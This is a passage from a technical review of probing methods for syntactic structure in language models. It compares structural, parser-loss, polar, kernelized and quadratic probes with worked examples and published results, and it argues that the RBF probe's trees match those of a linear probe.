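The squared distances all equal the tree distances. For example, "dogs" and "small" differ by 1 in each coordinate, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In general, a path of m edges consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. The star-shaped sentence works too, with its three dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Coenen and colleagues also prove that any power below 2 fails for some trees. A lower power would require the angles between a word's dependents to exceed a right angle by some fixed margin, and only a limited number of dependents can be placed that way.

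An exact fit for n words requires n − 1 dimensions, so a probe of rank 64 can match every distance only in sentences of up to 65 words. This limit may be related to the rank at which UUAS stops improving. But the spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, which a probe might get right with fewer dimensions.

Random vectors can supply these perpendicular directions, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Placing each word at its head's position plus a random vector of length about 1 therefore gives roughly the right squared distances. This shows that such a code is possible and easy to build, but not that BERT uses it. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to BERT-large, the average squared distance across a single edge ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of relation, whereas an exact match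 to tree distance would give 1. In a companion article, Google's PAIR research group suggests that the differences may reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence, or a tree whose edges have different lengths.

### The same matrix with a parser's loss

Getting all the distances right is harder than getting the tree right. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix B and the distance formula but replaced the loss with one from a standard parser, the structured perceptron:

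loss = total predicted distance along the true tree − total along the minimum spanning tree

In the made-up predictions above, the true edges add up to 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.3 = 3.0 and the spanning tree to 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.9, so the loss is 0.1. The two edges that both trees share cancel, so training shortens the distance between "chased" and "cats" and lengthens the distance between "chased" and "small", which are the changes needed to recover the true tree. Under Hewitt and Manning's loss, the largest error is the distance between "dogs" and "small", 2.1 instead of 3, although correcting it would not change the tree.

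A probe can satisfy the parser's loss by encoding only whether each pair of words is near or far. Suppose the predicted squared distance is 1 for each of the three true edges and 1.5 for all other pairs, which is geometrically possible. The spanning tree is then correct and the parser's loss is zero. But "cats" and "small" are equally far from "dogs", when one should be two edges away and the other three, and the rank correlation for "dogs" drops to 0.87.

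Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the two losses on the final layer of multilingual BERT, using trees from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks with a common annotation scheme. The parser's loss gave higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including an 11.1-point gain in English. The structural probe had higher DSpr in all nine, by a particularly wide margin in Japanese and Arabic.

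They then built the spanning tree from each probe's distances and replaced the distances with the number of edges between words in that tree. This turns distances that only separate near from far into a full range of distances. The mean difference in DSpr across the nine languages shrank to 0.0006, in favour of the parser's loss. The structural probe had therefore scored higher because of how the other probe expressed its distances, not because its trees were better. The parser's lead in UUAS did not produce a similar lead in DSpr. A single wrong edge can change the distances between many pairs of words, so a tree with more correct edges need not have better distances overall.

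Since the representation and the function class stayed the same, the 11.1-point gap comes from the training objective. A structural probe's UUAS can therefore considerably underestimate how much of the tree a matrix B could recover. The gap may be larger or smaller in the middle layers, where Hewitt and Manning got their best scores.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS because parsing researchers know it well and nobody had given a reason to prefer DSpr. One of their reviewers objected that a loss with a built-in tree can't show whether trees emerged by themselves. They replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances. That is true, but the two probes test different claims. If the parser succeeds, the representation separates linked words from unlinked ones. Hewitt and Manning claimed that it also encodes how far apart the unlinked words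 are, and DSpr on the original distances is the relevant score for that claim.

### Grammar without familiar words

Both versions could be using meaning as well as grammar. In "Dogs chased small cats", knowing that cats can be small and that dogs chase cats already suggests most of the links. To remove such cues, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, took probes trained on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced words in the test sentences of an English treebank with invented ones that look English, such as a made-up plural noun for a real one, and kept the grammatical endings and the correct tree the same.

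With the parser's loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still beat a baseline of fastText vectors with position information by 20.4 points.

In Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's comparison, the structural probe kept less of its DSpr lead over a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common edges for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

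The small leads on ordinary text are as informative as the drop, since they show how much of DSpr a probe can get from sentence length and word position. Unlabelled, undirected trees are also an easy target, because five words allow only 125 of them, compared with more than a billion when each edge has a direction and one of 36 types.

The drop doesn't show that the models lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't claim that it does. Training on real sentences doesn't discourage a probe from using cues from meaning. A probe trained on nonsense might find directions that encode grammar alone, but the researchers had too few invented words to train one. The models had also never seen the invented words, so their representations may have been worse.

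### Adding direction to distance

Distance is symmetric, so a structural probe can't distinguish who chases whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *polar probe*, which also uses the direction of the projected difference, B(hᵢ − hⱼ). Its loss is Hewitt and Manning's plus a second term, computed over pairs of edges. This term pushes the cosine between two edges' projected differences toward 1 if the edges have the same type, such as subject, and toward 0 if they have different types.

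After training, the prototype for each type is its average projected difference. A new edge gets the type whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine with the edge's projected difference, and the sign of that cosine determines which word is the head. The function class for distances is unchanged because B is still a single matrix.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how well the cosine between two edges identifies whether they have the same type. The polar probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, the structural probe 0.74 and the raw representations 0.80. Beating the structural probe is weak evidence because it was never trained to preserve edge types, so the raw representations are a better comparison. They do fairly well because words of the same part of speech cluster together, which gives some information about the relation between two words. On a model with random weights, the polar probe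 scored at chance (0.50), so it can't create the pattern by itself.

At layer 16, the polar probe gave the right link, direction and type for 70.2% of edges in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama 2 7B and 60.6% in Mistral 7B. Its UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's. The best rank was around 128.

The two parts of the loss cannot both reach zero on every sentence. In "small black cats", both adjectives modify "cats" in the same way. If both edges had length 1 and pointed in the same direction, "small" and "black" would be at the same point, although they are two edges apart in the parse tree. The spanning tree would then link them to each other and lose one of the true edges. Training therefore trades one part of the loss against the other, and edges of the same type end up with cosines somewhat below 1.

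The same limit appears when the method is applied to meaning instead of grammar. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave models short descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." The descriptions covered five domains: the order of variables, layouts on a grid, interactions between people, family trees and metro maps. Each text ended with a list of its entities in a fixed order, and the probe read the representations of those final mentions so that it could not rely on related entities appearing close together in the description.

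In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.80, and the relation-type score peaked at 0.50 to 0.70. Both were near zero in a model with random weights. A probe of rank about 32 achieved most of this performance. Scores fell substantially on names that had not occurred in training, but stayed well above chance. They also fell as the number of entities grew. For interactions between people and for metro maps, adding two entities cut the relation-type score by more than half.

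This version trains on the rank order of plain distances, so squaring them would make little difference. It tests a weaker claim about distances than the 2019 probe, which had to match the number of steps. Some structures still don't fit. For example, if "mother of" and "father of" were fixed directions, a person's mother's father and father's mother would be at the same point, because vector addition gives the same result in either order.

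Some evidence suggests that the directions affect the model's answers. When the model answered questions about the text, larger errors in the predicted types correlated with lower scores for the correct answer, and pushing a representation along a prototype changed that answer's probability. Errors in the distances did not correlate with the scores.

### Edges that the probes miss

A high average UUAS can hide systematic errors, because most edges in ordinary text are short. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on English web text and checked which true edges appeared in the spanning tree. They also tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

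Accuracy fell as the two words got farther apart in the sentence. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree, and ten levels down the probes did no better than distances between raw representations. On average, though, the probes beat both the raw representations and a word-order baseline by a wide margin.

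In sentences with a single prepositional phrase, such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked the verb to the nearer noun and produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It did somewhat better on BERT-large, which can use the words on both sides of each word. Hewitt and Manning's paper suggests that a model could make a verb agree with its subject because the subject is closer in the tree than any other noun. These errors count against that idea, since the probe's distances often place the wrong noun closer to the verb.

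How predictable a word was had almost no effect on accuracy. This need not conflict with the results with nonsense words, because the model has learned a meaning and a part of speech for a real word, even an unexpected one, but not for an invented word.

The 2025 study offers several explanations for the errors. Most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, which may bias B towards short distances. The model may also encode syntax in a curved form that no linear map can flatten. Kernelized probes address this possibility by changing the function class. Alternatively, the model may represent the tree incorrectly.

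If probes measured the syntax that models rely on, models with higher UUAS should also be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Structural-probe UUAS explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. For subject–verb agreement, it explained less than 1%.

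The structural probe's only significant correlation was with agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues treat it cautiously because a control probe trained only to predict similarity between words also correlated with one of the grammar tests. A comparison of 32 models could easily miss a weak relationship, but they also compared individual sentences from four difficult test sets, checking whether the probe found the relevant edge and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

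## Kernelized structural probes

A structural probe applies a linear map B, so it will miss some syntactic edges if the model encodes syntax nonlinearly. A neural network in place of B might find them, but it would have many more parameters, and a better score could come from its size. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, therefore kept B and changed how the probe measures distance after applying it. All their probes have the same number of parameters as the linear one.

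### The kernel trick for distances

Suppose a fixed function φ turns a vector x into a longer list of features, such as all products of two coordinates. The squared distance between two of these lists depends only on inner products:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = φ(x)·φ(x) + φ(y)·φ(y) − 2φ(x)·φ(y)

A kernel k(x, y) gives φ(x)·φ(y) directly from x and y. The squared distance between φ(x) and φ(y) is therefore k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y), which can be calculated without computing φ.

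For x = (1, 2), y = (3, 1) and the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)², the inner products are x·x = 5, y·y = 10 and x·y = 5, so the squared distance in feature space is 25 + 100 − 2 × 25 = 75. Computing the features (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) explicitly gives the same result. They are (1, 2√2, 4) for x and (9, 3√2, 1) for y, which differ by 8, √2 and 3, and 64 + 2 + 9 = 75. Vectors with 64 coordinates would have 2,080 features, but the kernel calculation would still use only the three inner products. The RBF kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so its distances have to be computed from kernel values.

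Schölkopf's *The Kernel Trick for Distances* gives the condition for a similarity function k to be an inner product in some feature space. For any points xᵢ and any coefficients cᵢ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must not be negative, because it is the squared length of the vector Σcᵢφ(xᵢ), where φ maps points to the feature space. Functions that meet this condition are called *positive definite*. For distances, the condition only has to hold when the coefficients add up to zero, because moving the origin changes inner products but not distances.

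The function −‖x − y‖^β satisfies the weaker condition for 0 < β ≤ 2, and the squared distance in its feature space is ‖x − y‖^β. Hewitt and Manning were therefore choosing between kernels when they fitted squared distance (β = 2) to syntax trees rather than plain distance (β = 1), which worked less well for them.

### Four kernels on the same projection

White and colleagues apply each kernel to the projected vectors x = Bhᵢ and y = Bhⱼ. In the table, D is ‖x − y‖², the squared distance used by the linear structural probe.

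| Kernel | k(x, y) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·y | D |
| Polynomial | (x·y + c)^p | (x·x + c)^p + (y·y + c)^p − 2(x·y + c)^p |
| Sigmoid | tanh(a x·y + b) | tanh(a x·x + b) + tanh(a y·y + b) − 2 tanh(a x·y + b) |
| RBF | exp(−D/2σ²) | 2 − 2 exp(−D/2σ²) |

The last formula is short because every vector has an RBF similarity of 1 to itself. Training changes only B, and the constants c, p, a, b and σ are hyperparameters. The loss is still the absolute difference between predicted distance and tree distance.

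White and colleagues also add a penalty on the matrix M = BᵀB, either the Frobenius penalty, which is the sum of M's squared entries, or the trace penalty, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Suppose M has two nonzero eigenvalues of 1 for one probe and a single nonzero eigenvalue of 2 for another. The trace is 2 for both probes, but the Frobenius penalty is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. The Frobenius penalty thus favours spreading the weight over many directions, while the trace penalty allows a few strong ones and encourages a low rank. The trace of M is also the sum of the squared entries of B, so the trace penalty is ordinary weight decay on B.

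### Results in six languages

The experiment used the final layer of multilingual BERT and trees from Universal Dependencies. For each language, White and colleagues took up to 12,000 sentences and split them 80–10–10 into training, test and development sets.

| Language | UUAS linear | UUAS polynomial | UUAS sigmoid | UUAS RBF | DSpr linear | DSpr polynomial | DSpr RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
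| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 | 0.6737 | 0.5751 | 0.6937 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 | 0.7382 | 0.7635 | 0.7213 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 | 0.7560 | 0.7401 | 0.7382 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 | 0.7026 | 0.6966 | 0.6918 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 | 0.5116 | 0.5776 | 0.5379 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 | 0.6784 | 0.6421 | 0.6841 |

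The RBF kernel raised UUAS in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 points, and each gain was significant at the 5% level in permutation tests. It lowered DSpr in English, Finnish and Korean. The polynomial kernel improved both scores in English and Tamil and lowered both in the other four languages. The sigmoid kernel had the worst UUAS and DSpr in every language.

White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. Since the other two nonlinear kernels gave no consistent gain, they reason that the RBF kernel's gain must come from its particular form, and they look for an explanation in BERT's architecture.

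### The resemblance to attention

Multiplying out the squared distance splits the RBF kernel into three factors:

exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) = exp(x·y/σ²) × exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²) × exp(−‖y‖²/2σ²)

An attention head divides the inner product of a query and a key by the square root of their dimension, then takes the exponential. The RBF kernel's factor exp(x·y/σ²) has the same form if σ² equals that square root and B is both the query map and the key map. White and colleagues also assume that all projected vectors have length 1, which makes the kernel's other two factors constant. They conclude that attention is roughly an RBF kernel, and speculate that BERT stores syntax in a form that attention can use.

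The assumption that all the vectors have equal lengths is stronger than necessary. Only the vectors a token attends to need equal lengths, because any factor that depends on the attending token alone cancels in the softmax over the sentence. However, nothing in the probe's training makes those lengths equal.

Sharing one map between queries and keys is a more serious restriction because it makes the score symmetric, whereas in a real head a noun can attend to its verb without the verb attending back. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* by training an attention head from scratch as a probe for directed dependency trees. The head gives each possible tree a probability proportional to the product of the attention weights on its edges, and training raises the probability of the true tree. They used these probabilities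 to estimate how many bits of information about the tree a head could extract.

They estimate the total for an average English sentence at 31.2 bits, using a larger network. Separate query and key maps extracted up to 28.0 bits, at layer 7 of BERT, while a single shared map extracted at most 23. Part of the difference may come from the direction of the edges. Their English sentences average 15 words. Any of the 15 words in an undirected tree could be its root, and specifying which one takes 3.9 bits. The probes of White and colleagues predict undirected trees, so symmetry is probably less of a limitation for them.

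When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights of BERT's own heads instead of training new ones, none of the heads produced attention weights that strongly resembled syntax trees. BERT's heads could read syntax from these vectors, but whether they do is an open question. The vectors that White and colleagues probed come from the last attention layer, so they don't enter another one. White and colleagues reply that the final vectors should keep roughly the same form as earlier ones, because each layer of BERT adds its output to its input.

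Even if all these assumptions hold, the resemblance is no reason to prefer the RBF probe to the linear one. For vectors of length 1, D equals 2 − 2x·y, so the word with the largest attention weight is also the nearest word by linear distance.

### The same matrix always gives the same tree

A more basic difficulty is that the RBF distance ranks all pairs of words in the same order as D. The distance is 2 − 2 exp(−D/2σ²), which increases with D for any value of σ.

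The spanning tree and DSpr depend only on that order, so squaring the distances doesn't change them for a fixed B either. The textbook chapter *Minimum Spanning Trees* includes the general fact about trees as an exercise.

In "Small cats slept", the true edges join "small" to "cats" and "cats" to "slept". Suppose a matrix B gives D = 1 for "small" and "cats", 2 for "small" and "slept", and 3 for "cats" and "slept". The spanning tree then wrongly joins "small" to "slept". With σ² = 0.72, the RBF distances are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which produce the same wrong tree, as would any other value of σ.

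For a given B, the linear and RBF probes produce the same trees and the same DSpr, so the matrix that scored 62.77 in English with the RBF distance would score the same with the ordinary distance. A linear map of BERT's final layer can therefore recover at least that many edges, and the linear baseline, which scored 57.96, was not the best such map. The higher RBF score is not evidence that the syntax is nonlinear.

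The RBF kernel changes which distances the probe can output, but it doesn't let the probe predict any trees that a linear probe can't. For predicting trees, the RBF probe is a linear structural probe with a different training objective. This follows directly from an equation in White and colleagues' paper, although they don't draw the conclusion and no published reply appears to have done so. Diego-Simón and colleagues still cite the paper as an example of a nonlinear probe that relaxes the linear constraint.

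### How the bounded distance changes training

The two probes must therefore have learned different matrices. One likely reason is that the squared RBF distance is always below 2, while tree distances often exceed 2.

The target distance for two linked words is 1, and the RBF distance equals 1 when D is about 1.39σ², so training moves linked words toward that separation. For any other pair, the tree distance is at least 2, so the prediction is always too small and training can only push the words further apart. The push is the same whether they are two edges apart or ten, so relabelling every tree distance above 2 as 2 would not change what B learns. The objective therefore only trains B to keep linked words near each other and all other pairs far apart.

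The push also weakens as words move apart, because the exponential shrinks. With σ = 1, its strength relative to a change in D is 0.61 at D = 1 and 0.007 at D = 10. Training therefore concentrates on unlinked words that are still close together, which are the ones that cause mistakes in the spanning tree. In the ordinary loss, by contrast, 90% of the terms for a 20-word sentence penalize errors in the exact distance between unlinked words, because only 19 of the 190 word pairs are edges.

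The next table compares two made-up matrices, B₁ and B₂, on "Dogs chased small cats", again with σ² = 0.72. The total error is the sum of absolute differences from the tree distances.

| Pair | Tree distance | B₁, linear | B₁, RBF | B₂, linear | B₂, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chased | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| small, cats | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| chased, cats | 1 | 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
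| dogs, cats | 2 | 1.4 | 1.24 | 3.5 | 1.82 |
| chased, small | 2 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 3.5 | 1.82 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 7.0 | 1.98 |
| Total error | | 1.1 | 2.80 | 7.0 | 1.37 |

With either distance, B₂ gives the right tree and B₁ gives the wrong one, because B₁ puts "dogs" closer to "cats" than "chased" is. But B₁ has the lower linear loss, while B₂ has the lower RBF loss. Rescaling B₂ can't bring its linear loss below B₁'s, because its total error stays above 2.2 at any scale.

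White and colleagues noticed both the upper limit and the weakening push, and suggest that these partly explain why the RBF probe does well on UUAS but less well on DSpr. Since the two probes can produce the same trees, a difference in training must explain the whole gain in UUAS. A change of loss can have an effect this large. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the linear probe with a parser's loss, which also requires only separating near words from far ones, UUAS in English rose by 11.1 points, more than twice the gain from the RBF kernel.

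The RBF probe's DSpr is surprisingly good given that its training loss does not distinguish a tree distance of 3 from one of 8. It is higher than the linear probe's DSpr in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, and where it is lower, the gap is less than 0.02. Learning to separate linked from unlinked words seems to put much of the longer-distance structure in the right order too, although word position alone can also produce a fairly high DSpr.

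### Was the baseline regularized?

The penalty on M is another possible source of the gain. White and colleagues credit the improvement in their abstract to the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization". They list the baseline's kernel as "None" in the results table and describe the baseline as a re-implementation of Hewitt and Manning's probe, whose loss has no such penalty. They do not say whether they added one to the baseline. They also do not report which penalty they used for each result, its strength, the rank of B or the value of σ.

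If the kernelized probes had a penalty and the linear ones did not, some of the kernelized probes' gain may come from less overfitting. Tamil had the largest gain and has by far the smallest treebank of the six, with only a few hundred training sentences. This fits that explanation, but one language is weak evidence. Training both the linear and the RBF distance with and without the same penalty would separate the effect of the kernel from that of the penalty.

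### Kernels that can change the tree

Unlike the RBF kernel, the polynomial kernel can reorder distances. Suppose each word's representation is a single number, and three words have the values −1.1, 0.5 and 1. Whatever B is, the linear probe links 0.5 to each of the other two. With p = 2 and c = 0, the polynomial kernel compares the squares, which are 1.21, 0.25 and 1, so −1.1 and 1 become the closest pair. The probe can therefore find a tree that links words with similar absolute values.

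The polynomial probe can also imitate the linear one if c is positive. For p = 2, its squared distance is

‖x‖⁴ + ‖y‖⁴ − 2(x·y)² + 2cD

Shrinking B reduces the first three terms much faster than the last, so the order of the distances approaches the order of D. The polynomial probe can therefore produce any tree that the linear probe can, apart from ties. Its UUAS in Basque is 8.3 points below the linear probe's, and this gap must come from training. Shrinking B would make all the predicted distances too small, so the loss penalizes this solution even where its trees are better.

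The polynomial probe's gains in English and Tamil could reflect nonlinear structure, but only its DSpr in those two languages exceeds what the experiment shows a linear map can reach. Its UUAS is below the RBF probe's in all six languages, and a linear map can match the RBF probe's trees, so no UUAS in the experiment is too high for a linear map. In English and Tamil, its DSpr is higher than that of both the linear and the RBF probe. These two results may still have come from the penalty or from the different scale of the polynomial distances.

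The sigmoid kernel has a separate problem. It is not positive definite even when a and b are positive, although White and colleagues keep them positive on the understanding that this is sufficient. With a = b = 1 and two words projected to the numbers 1 and 2, the squared distance is tanh(2) + tanh(5) − 2 tanh(3), or about −0.03. A squared distance cannot be negative, so the sigmoid probe's poor results are weak evidence about whether BERT's syntax is nonlinear.

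### A second test in English

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the experiment because they found the original paper unclear about how it computed distances. They instead designed a simpler probe that applies a nonlinear function to each projected word vector separately and then takes the ordinary distance between the results. They trained it on the English Web Treebank and tested every layer of BERT and BERT-large.

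| Model, last layer | Linear | "RBF" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.65 | 69.71 | 3.06 |
| BERT-large | 60.10 | 60.77 | 0.67 |

The probe has the same name, but its function, exp(−‖Bh‖²/2σ²), compares a word with the origin instead of with another word. Taken literally, the formula maps each word to a single number between 0 and 1. The minimum spanning tree of points on a line is always a chain, which can recover at most two of the three edges in "Dogs chased cats yesterday" because all three meet at "chased". Pal and Pawar report a UUAS of almost 70%, which seems too high for chains, so they probably applied the exponential to each coordinate of Bh.

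In that case each coordinate acts as a bell-shaped hidden unit, and the probe resembles a single-hidden-layer network followed by a distance calculation. It can reorder distances, so the argument about identical trees doesn't apply to it. Its gains could reflect nonlinear structure, but the nonlinear function also changes how the loss treats near and far words, as the RBF kernel does.

Pal and Pawar also varied the rank of B from 1 to 256 and found no gain in UUAS beyond 64 or 128, as Hewitt and Manning had found for linear probes. When they gave BERT each word without its sentence, all the probes did worse and their scores fell in deeper layers, which indicates that the probes depend on context and not only on which words occur. Neither check separates the effect of the function class from that of training. The paper reports no repeated runs or significance tests, which matters for a difference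 as small as 0.67 points.

### Where a nonlinear probe might help

An average UUAS is an imprecise test for nonlinear structure, because a linear probe does much better on some grammatical relations than on others. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* measures this variation for rank-64 linear probes on five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B. Passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten", were among the relations the probes handled best, and adverbial clauses were among those they handled worst, although the two relations are about equally common in the data.

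Two factors predicted most of the variation between relations: how far apart the linked words tend to be in the sentence, and how varied the relation's heads are, judged by the similarity of their word vectors. Relations with more varied heads were harder to recover, even after accounting for distance.

A structural probe has to use the same matrix B to bring dependents close to heads of every kind. If a model encodes the same relation along different directions for different kinds of head, a polynomial probe could use products of features to switch between them, while a linear probe's B would be a compromise between them. The polynomial probe's advantage should then be largest for relations with varied heads, a pattern that a general improvement in training would not obviously produce. White and colleagues report only averages over all relations, as do Pal and Pawar.

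## Quadratic and polynomial probes on one representation

A quadratic probe learns a separate coefficient for every product of two coordinates, whereas a polynomial kernel fixes the relative weights of its feature products in advance.

### Every product or only a few

The score of a full quadratic probe is hᵀWh + wᵀh + b. With two coordinates, this is

W₁₁h₁² + (W₁₂ + W₂₁)h₁h₂ + W₂₂h₂² + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b

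Only the sum W₁₂ + W₂₁ affects the score, so each pair of coordinates needs one coefficient instead of two. There are d(d + 1)/2 products, including the squares. At d = 4,096, the probe has 8,394,753 coefficients, including the linear terms and bias, while a linear probe has 4,097.

Lee and Kondor measured training time on Pythia, a family of small language models, using probes that predict whether a word is singular or plural. At d = 512, the full quadratic probe took 44 minutes to train and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.917, while the linear probe took 38 seconds and reached 0.919. At d = 768, the quadratic probe exceeded their compute limit.

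Limiting the CP rank makes the probe affordable. The score becomes

Σᵣ αᵣ(uᵣᵀh + cᵣ)(vᵣᵀh + eᵣ) + wᵀh + b

where each of the R terms multiplies two linear scores. With one term, the probe in *WAQS* has 12,289 parameters at d = 4,096 and takes about twice as long to train as a linear probe.

The CP rank can be lower than the rank of W. A product of two linear scores s and t equals ¼(s + t)² − ¼(s − t)², so a single term can give W a rank of 2. h₁² + h₂² also has rank 2 but needs two terms, because in two dimensions a single product is zero along a whole line, whereas h₁² + h₂² is zero only at the origin. A low CP rank therefore suits targets that depend on whether two features match. It is much less suited to a target like the length of a vector, which needs one term per coordinate.

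### XOR when the features are mixed

For features a and b with values ±1, the product ab solves XOR, but a model may not store a and b in separate coordinates. It might instead store h₁ = a + b + 1 and h₂ = a − b.

| a | b | a = b? | h₁ | h₂ | h₁h₂ | ¼(h₁ − 1)² − ¼h₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
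| −1 | +1 | no | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The last column equals ab, which factors into ½(h₁ + h₂ − 1) times ½(h₁ − h₂ − 1), so one product of linear scores is still enough. The expanded form contains two squares, a linear term and a constant, but no h₁h₂ term. The product h₁h₂ alone does not work here because no threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2.

A probe restricted to a few chosen products of coordinates can succeed in one coordinate system and fail in another, even though the CP rank is 1 in both. Lee and Kondor changed the coordinate system in their XOR experiment by mixing the features at random, and the full quadratic probe still succeeded because it included every product required.

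### One Gaussian per class

Quadratic scores also follow from a simple statistical model. Suppose the representations in each class have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. By Bayes' rule, the log of the odds in favour of class 1 over class 0 is

−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(h − μ₀) + constant

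*WAQS* shows that the quadratic part of this score is −½hᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)h. If the covariances match, this part is zero and the score is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). If they differ, the boundary between the classes is curved.

For a one-dimensional example, let both classes have mean 0, with variance 1 for class 1 and variance 4 for class 0. If the classes are equally common, the score is 0.69 − 0.375x², which is positive when x is between −1.36 and 1.36. This rule is right 66% of the time. A linear probe can only pick a single threshold, and the best one is right 58% of the time.

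XOR is an extreme case of this. Both classes have mean zero, and the covariance between a and b is +1 in the class where they agree and −1 in the class where they disagree. With noise of variance 0.1 added to each feature, the formula gives a score of 9.5ab. Fitting a Gaussian to each class therefore solves XOR, even though each class is a pair of clusters. The method fails on parity over three features because both classes then have mean zero and uncorrelated features, so their Gaussians are identical and the score is zero everywhere.

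A linear probe may already do well if the class means are far apart, so unequal covariances don't guarantee a large gain from a quadratic probe. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) describes such a signal in language models. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression scored 0.963 and a multi-layer network 0.962.

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) is an early example of probing with Gaussian class models. It uses them to find which coordinates of a word's representation carry grammatical properties such as tense and gender. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates one at a time, with a new network trained for every candidate, would take about 38,400 training runs per property. A Gaussian needs fitting only once, because dropping a coordinate only requires deleting its entries from the mean and the covariance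 matrix.

Across 36 languages, a property needed about 35 coordinates on average in multilingual BERT and about 10 in fastText. Both representations were tested with the same probe, so these results don't show whether the curved boundaries helped. The counts also depend on the coordinate system, because rotating BERT's vectors would leave their information unchanged but could spread a property over many more coordinates or concentrate it in one.

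The Gaussian assumption also caused problems. Adding a coordinate can never reduce the true information about a property, but Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' estimate began to fall after a certain number of coordinates. Some coordinates were visibly not Gaussian, and overfitting may have contributed, since a covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 separate entries per class. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found the same decline, and its own probes did far better than the Gaussian one on large sets of coordinates.

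### From equal outputs to polynomials

Lee and Kondor give a more general argument for polynomial probes. It starts from two models that produce the same output scores for every input. A language model computes these scores by multiplying its final hidden vector by a readout matrix, which has one row for each possible next token. The two models' hidden vectors can differ even if their scores are the same. For example, one model might store a number at twice the size that the other does and give it half the weight in the readout.

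Lee and Kondor prove that such differences are always *affine*, meaning that an invertible matrix G and a shift t turn one model's final hidden vector h₁ into the other's, h₂ = Gh₁ + t. If these vectors have length d, we can pick d tokens whose readout rows are linearly independent and stack those rows into a square matrix for each model, Λ₁ and Λ₂. Equal scores mean that Λ₂h₂ = Λ₁h₁, so h₂ = Λ₂⁻¹Λ₁h₁, with the same matrix for every input. The shift appears when the readout also adds a constant to each score. The proof requires both models to have hidden vectors of the same length d that span all d dimensions, and readout matrices of rank d. A similar result holds if only the output probabilities are equal.

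If f(h₁) is a useful score on the first model, then f(G⁻¹(h₂ − t)) gives the same values on the second. Lee and Kondor require a probe family that contains f to contain this translated function too. Otherwise a property could seem readable in one model and unreadable in the other, even though both hold the same information. Linear and full quadratic probes meet this requirement, but a probe limited to a fixed set of products, such as the product of the first two coordinates alone, does not.

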